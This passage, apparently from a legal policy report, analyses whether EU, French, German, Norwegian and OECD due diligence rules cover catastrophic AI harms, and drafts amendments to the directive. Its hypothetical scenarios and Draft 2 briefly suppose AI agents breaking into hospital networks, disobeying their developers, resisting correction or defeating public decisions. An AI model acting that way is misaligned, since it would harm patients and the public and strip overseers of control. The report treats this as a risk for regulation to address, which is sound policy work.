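The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris examined how close the causal link was between TotalEnergies' activities and its customers' emissions to decide whether the emissions "result from" those activities. Anyone who extracts and sells a barrel of oil makes its combustion inevitable, wherever and whenever it happens. TotalEnergies had also acknowledged that it could influence its customers' emissions, for example through its choice of investments.

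The order was narrower than the reasoning. TotalEnergies must add these emissions, and measures to address them, to its plan within six months. But a judge cannot impose detailed measures or a target, according to the court's summary, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026). The next hearing is on 21 January 2027. The company has appealed, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

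The judges also called it undeniable that "harmful emissions" in entry 15 of the directive's annex include greenhouse gases, and thought that deleting the climate article would not change this. This gives ClientEarth's reading of entry 15 some judicial support. The support is limited because a French court of first instance was interpreting French law, and it described Omnibus I as still going through the legislative process three months after it had entered into force.

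### Germany: a list with a catch-all

Germany's act has applied to the largest companies since 2023 and to those with at least 1,000 employees in Germany since 2024. Section 2(2) lists 11 prohibitions, most of them about work. One concerns security guards who injure or kill people because the company failed to instruct or control them, and the directive's drafters very likely took their example for entry 1 from it. But the German list does not include a general right to life.

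The twelfth item is a catch-all. It prohibits any other act, or omission in breach of duty, that meets two conditions:

- It is directly capable of impairing a protected legal position in a particularly serious way.
- Its unlawfulness is obvious on a reasonable assessment of all the circumstances.

The protected positions come from the two UN Covenants and the ILO conventions listed in the act's annex, so the catch-all provision can cover the right to life.

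It would still fit the AI scenarios badly. In Scenario B the impairment is serious, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether careless supervision of an agent is unlawful, so its unlawfulness is not obvious. In Scenario A the customer's crime also makes the company's omission less direct. Unlike the directive, the act recognises a human rights risk only where the facts make a violation sufficiently probable, so a company could exclude an unlikely disaster under the definition itself, before ranking any risks.

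The catch-all has had little practical effect. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the act, and no fine or court judgment is publicly known to rest on item 12, so German practice offers no example of an authority using such a clause against a new kind of harm. The best-known disputes, such as the lorry drivers' strike over unpaid wages at Gräfenhausen in 2023, concern matters that the list already covers. The list may be good enough for ordinary supply chains, or the conditions of the catch-all may be too strict for anyone to rely on it.

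Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to replace the act with a law implementing the directive. In September 2025 the government proposed to abolish the reporting duty and keep fines only for serious breaches, without changing the list. Unless Germany repeals the act sooner, its definition could remain in use until the directive's deadline in July 2028.

### The UN Guiding Principles and Norway's Transparency Act

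The UN Guiding Principles cover all internationally recognised human rights, and the instruments they list are only a minimum. The UN's interpretive guide describes an adverse impact as an action that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. Unlike the directive's definition, this one does not require an abuse or a breach.

The principles also cover more of a company's relationships. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm that is directly linked to its "operations, products or services" by its business relationships, which can include customers, even if it has not contributed to that harm. But the principles are not binding, so they could be drafted without considering whether a company might be fined for misunderstanding them.

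Norway put much of this approach into law. Its act defines fundamental human rights as internationally recognised rights found, "among other places", in the two Covenants and the ILO's core conventions, so the list of treaties is not exhaustive. Companies must carry out due diligence in line with the OECD Guidelines. Anyone may ask a company in writing how it deals with actual and potential harm, and the company must normally answer within three weeks.

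This right to information makes the act useful even where its definition is uncertain. A Norwegian patients' association could ask a developer covered by the act how it keeps its AI agents out of hospital networks, without first proving that a failure would violate anyone's rights. The Norwegian Consumer Authority, which supervises compliance with the act, has focused more on whether companies publish their reports and answer such requests than on the limits of human rights.

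The act is narrower in other respects. It does not cover environmental harm as such, and its "business partners" are the company's suppliers, not its customers. Scenario A would therefore depend on the developer's own contribution, as it does under the directive.

### The OECD Guidelines and the AI guidance

The OECD Guidelines are recommendations from governments to multinational companies. The 2023 revision made clear that due diligence extends to technological innovation, and that companies developing new technology should anticipate the harm it may do. The OECD followed this with its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026 according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

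#### What counts as an adverse impact

The guidance's glossary defines adverse impacts by the subjects of the Guidelines: human rights (including workers' rights), the environment, bribery and corruption, disclosure, and consumer interests. It has no list of AI harms, and technology is not one of the subjects. The 2023 revision of the Guidelines requires companies to look at what their technology does, but the harm must still concern one of these subjects.

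Those subjects are wide, however. The OECD describes risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on "people, the environment and society", and society is missing from the directive's definition. It also counts AI "incidents" and "hazards" as risks. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
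- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- failure to respect human rights, or a breach of labour or intellectual property law
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network but disabled nothing, the break-in would be a hazard, so a developer could not dismiss a near miss just because nobody was hurt.

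#### Mass-casualty misuse and loss of control

The guidance mentions ways AI could be misused to cause mass casualties, but not the scale of the harm. A box listing high-risk uses, drawn from the AI Act and a G7 code of conduct, begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including how AI can lower the barriers to developing or acquiring weapons. Under the guidance, companies should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It suggests checking customers' identities, refusing users who pose a significant risk, filtering outputs and limiting how many outputs a user can obtain.

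The OECD does not use the phrase "loss of control" here, but some of its advice would help to prevent it. A company that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one. It should apply the best available alignment techniques, which aim to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. It should also consider how systems interact, because two systems that are harmless separately may do harm together. None of this advice deals with the passive route in Scenario C.

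#### The complaint that it names too few risks

OECD Watch, the network that represents civil society at the OECD, is disappointed that the guidance "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". It wanted a list of harms to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society, with examples. It also criticises the guidance for containing nothing specific about governments as users of AI. Petterson reports that TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, made a similar complaint about labour rights.

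The omission was deliberate. The OECD says it takes a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen", meaning that the guidance does not depend on a list of risks and so will not go out of date when new ones appear. That is a reasonable aim for guidance on AI, but it leaves companies to do much of the work of identifying risks themselves. A developer that has never thought about losing control of its agents will not find that risk spelled out in the guidance. This is less of a problem for Scenario A, because weapons are among the few dangers the guidance does name.

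OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it applies the whole due diligence process to AI, including consultation and remedies. The OECD plans to publish examples online for particular risks and users, which could fill some of the gaps.

#### How closely the company is involved

A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help to repair the damage. If the harm is only "directly linked" to its products through a business relationship, the company should use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm.

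The guidance illustrates the difference with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. One customer uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to this harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the design lacked safeguards and the customer had already been fined for unlawfully obstructing a union. A university obtains the same software after saying it is for research, but uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The seller does not contribute to this harm, because neither the stated use nor anything about the university gave it reason to expect harm.

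Most customers in Scenario A would look like the university, because a general-purpose model is intended for innocent uses and a careful attacker would not reveal the plan. The developer would then probably be only directly linked to the deaths, unless its monitoring had flagged the customer or its safeguards were so poor that it had substantially facilitated the attack. Either way, the developer should have looked for the danger beforehand, but under the directive, a customer's use may fall outside the duty.

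Each participating government runs an office called a National Contact Point, where anyone can complain if a company ignores the guidance. The office can offer mediation, make recommendations and publish a final statement, but it cannot fine the company or order it to do anything.

### The case for a list and the case for an open standard

#### Certainty

Companies can plan more easily if they know in advance which harms the law covers. If this is left to the courts, an answer can take years, as in the TotalEnergies dispute. The associations first wrote to the company in October 2018, the court did not rule until June 2026, and the company's appeal could change the outcome.

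A list removes only some of this uncertainty. The directive's list contains open-ended words such as "abuse" and "measurable", which no court has yet interpreted under the directive. Courts also make an open standard more precise as they apply it, as the La Poste ruling shows, and companies can already consult the UN and OECD texts on which the French law draws. Still, a company that wants to know now whether it must consider greenhouse gases or biological weapons would prefer a law that tells it over having to pay for litigation to find out.

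#### Comparable enforcement

A list should help authorities in different countries reach similar results. This matters more for the directive than for the French law, because one court in Paris hears all French cases, while at least 27 national authorities will enforce the directive. If each had to decide what "harm to society" meant, companies could face very different demands depending on where they were based.

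The Court of Justice can settle the meaning of a general phrase for the whole EU, and the Commission's guidelines can reduce differences in interpretation before then. But cases take years to reach the Court, and authorities do not have to follow the guidelines, so a list has an advantage over a general phrase in the early years.

#### Fines

The 2017 French decision is the best evidence that fines need precise definitions. If a legislator replaced the directive's annex with "all human rights" but kept the 3% fines, the law would be open to a similar challenge.

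The French Constitutional Council's decision does not show that every open-ended standard is incompatible with fines. The Council was applying the French constitution, and it also objected to the number of companies and activities covered. EU data protection law allows heavy fines for failing to take security measures "appropriate" to the risk, an imprecise term. An authority can also order a company to correct a specific failure and fine it only if it disobeys. This makes the penalty fair, but it works badly for irreversible harm, because the first breach may cause it before the authority issues an order.

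#### New harms

An open-ended standard can cover dangers that lawmakers did not discuss when they wrote it. The French law does not mention climate change, yet a court applied it to climate change nine years after it passed. Lawmakers did not have to take the political risk of reopening the law.

To reach that result, however, judges could rely on several treaties, a large body of agreed science and a parliamentary record that mentioned the 2015 Paris climate conference. A court dealing with loss of control over AI would have far less to rely on. Even so, it could start addressing that risk in the first case, whereas an amendment to the annex after the 2031 review would probably not bind companies until the mid-2030s.

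A list also helps companies know which harms to look for, a benefit its critics tend to overlook. OECD Watch in effect complains that an open-ended text lets companies miss harms nobody has named. La Poste missed such harms in a plan that used the law's three general categories as its headings.

#### International norms

Under the UN and OECD standards, large companies are already expected to respect all human rights. If the directive covers fewer rights, they must either run two due diligence processes or do only what the law requires, and many would choose the second.

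Supporters of a list can argue that the UN and OECD were able to use broad wording because their standards are voluntary. This is a fair objection to fining companies under broad wording, but a much weaker one to requiring them to investigate. Investigating a danger that turns out to be outside the law takes some staff time, whereas a mistaken fine could cost the company tens of millions of euros.

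### The three scenarios under the French and OECD wording

The table assumes that the developer is large enough for each law to apply and could have foreseen the danger. The assumption about size is significant for France, because whether the French law applies depends on the number of employees, and an AI developer may have few.

| Scenario | Directive | French law | OECD text |
|---|---|---|---|
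| A: outbreak | Arguable, if poor safeguards are an "abuse" in the company's own operations | The harm is covered, but its link to the company's activities is doubtful | Yes, as foreseeable misuse |
| B: hospitals | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| C: a system defeats public decisions | Perhaps, through the clause for unlisted rights | Perhaps, as harm to fundamental freedoms | Probably |
| C: people come to rely on AI | Almost certainly not | Unlikely | Perhaps, as harm to society |

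Scenario B is simpler under the French law. The agent is part of the company's own activities, and both the patients who die and those who survive with injuries have suffered harm to their health. The claimants could therefore avoid the debate about what "abuse" means.

The TotalEnergies ruling helps the claimants in Scenario A less than it first seems. Oil is sold to be burned, but very few people who use an AI model will ever try to make a weapon with it, so the company can argue that the attack was not inevitable. *TotalEnergies* (2026), a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests extending the ruling to other companies whose customers generate significant emissions, which is very different from extending it to criminal misuse. The claimants' better argument is the court's other reason, influence. A developer that has published its model's weights has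 very little influence, but one that runs its own model does have it, and its published safety policies would be evidence of that, much as TotalEnergies' own statements were.

For Scenario C, the French law's reference to fundamental freedoms could include political participation, because France is a party to the ICCPR. A claimant would not have to show a "direct" impairment, which the directive's clause for unlisted rights requires. The court refused to accept the many causes of climate change as an excuse for TotalEnergies, and that reasoning would also help against a developer that blamed others for society's dependence on AI. But TotalEnergies could calculate its share of emissions in tonnes, and a developer has no comparable figure for its share of a loss of human control.

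The OECD text goes furthest, since it covers harm to society and includes guidance for businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. But it is written for companies and, as OECD Watch identified, contains little about governments as users. This is a weakness in Scenario C, which centres on a ministry that installs a system it cannot replace.

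## Three ways to write AI catastrophe into the directive

A legislator preparing for the 2031 review could copy the annex's own method, the casualty thresholds in California and New York law, or the general wording of the French law. The three illustrative drafts below turn these options into short provisions, and none is an existing proposal. All three would need ordinary legislation, because a delegated act cannot create a new entry or rewrite an article.

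### Draft 1: a treaty-based entry

An AI entry in the same form as the 16 listed rights could read:

> 17. The prohibition of using artificial intelligence systems to deprive people of life or of their part in public affairs, interpreted in line with Articles 6(1) and 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

This fits the annex well. Every member state has ratified the ICCPR, and the number 17 avoids changing the references to points 15 and 16 in the definition of an adverse environmental impact.

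The flaw is the word "using", which suggests that the company itself employs AI as a weapon. In Scenario A the customer does that, and in Scenario B nobody uses the agent to kill. The legislator can repair the draft by adding an example modelled on the uncontrolled guards in entries 1 and 2:

> 17. Without prejudice to point 1, the prohibition of depriving people of life or of their part in public affairs through artificial intelligence systems, interpreted in line with Articles 6(1) and 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Examples are a system that, due to a lack of safeguards or control by the company, kills a person, substantially helps someone to kill, or prevents a public authority from correcting it.

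The opening words make it harder for a company to argue that entry 1 never covered deaths caused by AI. "A lack of safeguards or control" is somewhat vague, but about as precise as the example of the guards, which the legislators considered clear enough to support fines. One death is enough, so the entry would also cover an automated car that kills a pedestrian because its maker tested it badly. On a broad reading of "abuse", entry 1 may already cover that death.

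### Draft 2: a threshold and a loss-of-control limb

> "Catastrophic AI impact" means that an artificial intelligence system which a company develops or operates:
>
> (i) materially contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than EUR 1 billion in property damage; or
>
> (ii) acts outside the company's control.

This definition would go into Article 3, not the annex. The legislator would also have to add the new term to Article 3(1)(d), which defines adverse impacts, and to Article 1(1)(a), which sets out the directive's subject matter. In the European Union's consolidated text, both provisions mention only human rights and environmental impacts.

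The great advantage of Draft 2 is that nobody has to show an abuse, but this also makes it fit badly with the rest of the directive. It is not based on a treaty, and AI developers could reasonably ask why they must look for deaths that involve no legal wrong when mining companies do not have to.

A numerical threshold is a clearer basis for fines than the word "abuse", although lawyers would still argue about "materially contributes". Before any incident, the threshold excludes less than it seems to, because the company must ask whether an incident could kill more than 50 people, and with a very capable model it often could.

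Limb (ii) is far too wide. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every copy on a customer's computer acts outside the developer's control, even if it only translates recipes. A better version would require both disobedience and harm:

> (ii) acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it, or prevents them from correcting or stopping it, and thereby causes a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or the defeat of a public authority's decision.

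The reference to infrastructure adapts the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. That definition requires a disruption to be "serious and irreversible". The draft omits "irreversible" because a hospital may restore its computers within days. The original limb would have unintentionally covered some of the passive route in Scenario C, which the new limb excludes because no system on that route disobeys anyone.

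### Draft 3: a general clause

> "Adverse safety impact" means serious harm to the life, health or safety of persons resulting from a company's products.

Like Draft 2, this would need changes to Articles 1 and 3. Its advantage is that it would cover technologies nobody has invented yet. But it would also cover cars, beer, ladders and the side effects of medicines, so much of European industry would face a second set of product safety duties. It might still miss Scenario B, because an agent the developer uses only internally is arguably not a product.

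The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, could serve as a narrower model for legislators. It bans the supply of certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Under its recital 12, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack reasonable and adequate safeguards, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

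Only part of this formula suits due diligence. A ban can sensibly exempt a system with adequate safeguards. If the definition of an adverse impact did the same, a company could decide that its safeguards were adequate, conclude that there was no potential impact, and never examine them. The legislator should therefore borrow the reference to foreseeable misuse and leave safeguards to the duty to take appropriate measures:

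> "Adverse safety impact" means death or serious injury to a large number of people, through one event or a series of connected events, as a reasonably foreseeable result of a company's operations, products or services, including their reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The clause would exclude ordinary road accidents and deaths from drinking because they are separate events, but it would cover an outbreak, which is a series of connected events. It would still cover aircraft, dams and chemical plants, which already have their own safety laws.

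It would remain the riskiest of the three for fines, because "a large number" has no fixed meaning. Article 25(4) reduces this risk a little by requiring supervisors to give a company time to fix a failure where possible, but they can still fine it afterwards. Replacing "a large number" with "more than 50" would help, but it would exclude a hospital attack that kills ten patients.

### How the reworded drafts compare

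The table asks whether each draft covers the harm, leaving aside whether the harm arises in the company's own operations.

| Test | Draft 1: treaty entry | Draft 2: threshold | Draft 3: general clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: outbreak | Yes, if poor safeguards substantially helped | Yes, if the model materially contributed | Yes |
| B: hospitals | Yes | Yes, even if one patient dies | Only if many patients die or suffer serious injury |
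| C: a system defeats public decisions | Yes | Yes | Not until many lives are at risk |
| C: people come to rely on AI | No | No | Not until many lives are at risk, and doubtful even then |
| Certainty for fines | Fair | Fairly good | Weak |
| Fit with the annex | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Ordinary products caught by accident | AI products with a fatal fault | Few | Aircraft, dams, chemical plants |

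Draft 1 seems best for a legislator who wants to change as little as possible. Draft 2 would be better for ending the argument about "abuse", but harder to defend as part of a human rights law.

### Why customers' misuse would stay outside

Each draft changes what counts as a harm, but not whose operations count under Article 8. A customer's use of a model would still fall outside the duty, even under Draft 3, which includes the words "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

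The directive may cover harm that results from the developer's own decisions. Before Omnibus I became law, BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, advised technology companies that the directive covers a product's impacts when they are connected to the company's own operations. Its examples include the design of AI systems and the sale of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution. If that reading is right, any of the drafts could cover poor safeguards in Scenario A, but none would help if a court rejected it.

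To remove the doubt, the legislator could add a third limb to the definition of "chain of activities" in Article 3(1)(g), again as an illustration:

> (iii) the use of the company's artificial intelligence models by any customer or user, to the extent that the company can restrict that use or could have restricted it before release.

The last few words matter because a developer that publishes its weights can no longer restrict their use, and the law should not reward it for that. The legislator would also have to amend Article 8, which refers to business partners. The directive defines these as entities, and a private person with a monthly subscription is probably not an entity.

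Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) argued for such a change in a letter to the negotiators. It pointed out that technology companies stay in contact with customers long after a sale, for instance by sending software updates, so they have more opportunity to act than most manufacturers. It also argued that a duty covering customers' use would help with dangers nobody had yet imagined, noting that legislators had no reason to worry about people making guns at home before 3D printing.

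### The case for using the AI Act instead

The strongest objection to all three drafts is that the EU already has a law for this, the AI Act. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The Commission can also designate models.

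Article 55 requires the providers of these models to:

- evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the models' development, release or use
- record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

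The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not weaken these duties. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no amendment to Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postponed the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, and simplified documentation for smaller companies. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, lists 2 December 2027 as one of the new dates. The postponement is a poor argument for using the directive instead, because companies will owe no duties under the directive until 2029.

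The AI Act has advantages over the directive. Article 55 covers the "use" of a model, so it deals with Scenario A directly. It does not require an abuse, and it applies to a developer with 200 employees. The Act also has a specialised supervisor, the Commission's AI Office. The Digital Omnibus gave that office sole responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). Few of the national authorities that will enforce the directive are likely to have comparable expertise. A company could also fairly object to explaining the same safety tests to two authorities.

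### What due diligence would add

Recital 36 of the European Union's Omnibus I supports having both the directive and the AI Act. It states that due diligence processes "complement, rather than replace, the specific legal obligations" that protect people. If the two laws conflict and pursue the same objectives, Article 1(3) of the directive gives priority to the AI Act's obligation where it is more specific or extensive. But the recital also says that such specific obligations fall outside the directive unless they include general due diligence. An opponent could cite this to argue that detailed rules on AI safety belong in the AI Act. The argument is stronger against Draft 2 than against Draft 1, because Draft 1 adds a harm to the general process without prescribing any tests.

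#### Remediation

Article 55 requires providers to report incidents and possible corrective measures, but not to compensate anyone. Under Article 12 of the directive, a company that has caused or jointly caused an adverse impact must provide a remedy, which can include reimbursing public authorities for necessary remedial measures. In Scenario B, the company could have to compensate patients and families and pay for part of the emergency response.

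This advantage is smaller in the other scenarios. If the customer alone caused the outbreak, the developer owes no remedy under Article 12. If people permanently lost control, no payment could restore it.

#### Consultation and complaints

Unlike Article 55, the directive requires a provider to consult the people whom its model might harm. People who complain about a severe impact are also entitled to meet the company's representatives. A hospital association could use such a meeting to discuss how the developer supervises its agents.

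#### Other companies and unreleased models

The duties in Article 55 apply only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A bank or telephone company that gives AI agents access to its networks is not normally such a provider, but the directive may well cover it. Specialised models can also fall outside Article 55. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that ESM3, a biological model, appears to fall outside it because of ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow guidelines. The directive would cover the developer of such a model only if the developer were large enough, for instance a major pharmaceutical company.

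The most important difference is that the directive covers models a developer uses only internally, as in Scenario B, while the Act might not. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. He thinks the Act could cover such models unless the developer built and uses them solely for scientific research, and he notes that the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The directive has no such exemptions, because it covers a company's own operations whether or not it releases the model.

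Legislators could fix most of these gaps by amending the AI Act, which would be a simpler way to cover misuse by customers than redefining the directive's chain of activities. The directive is the more natural place for remedies and for rules on large companies that use AI without developing it. Draft 1 would add remedies and cover those companies without creating a second system of AI safety tests.
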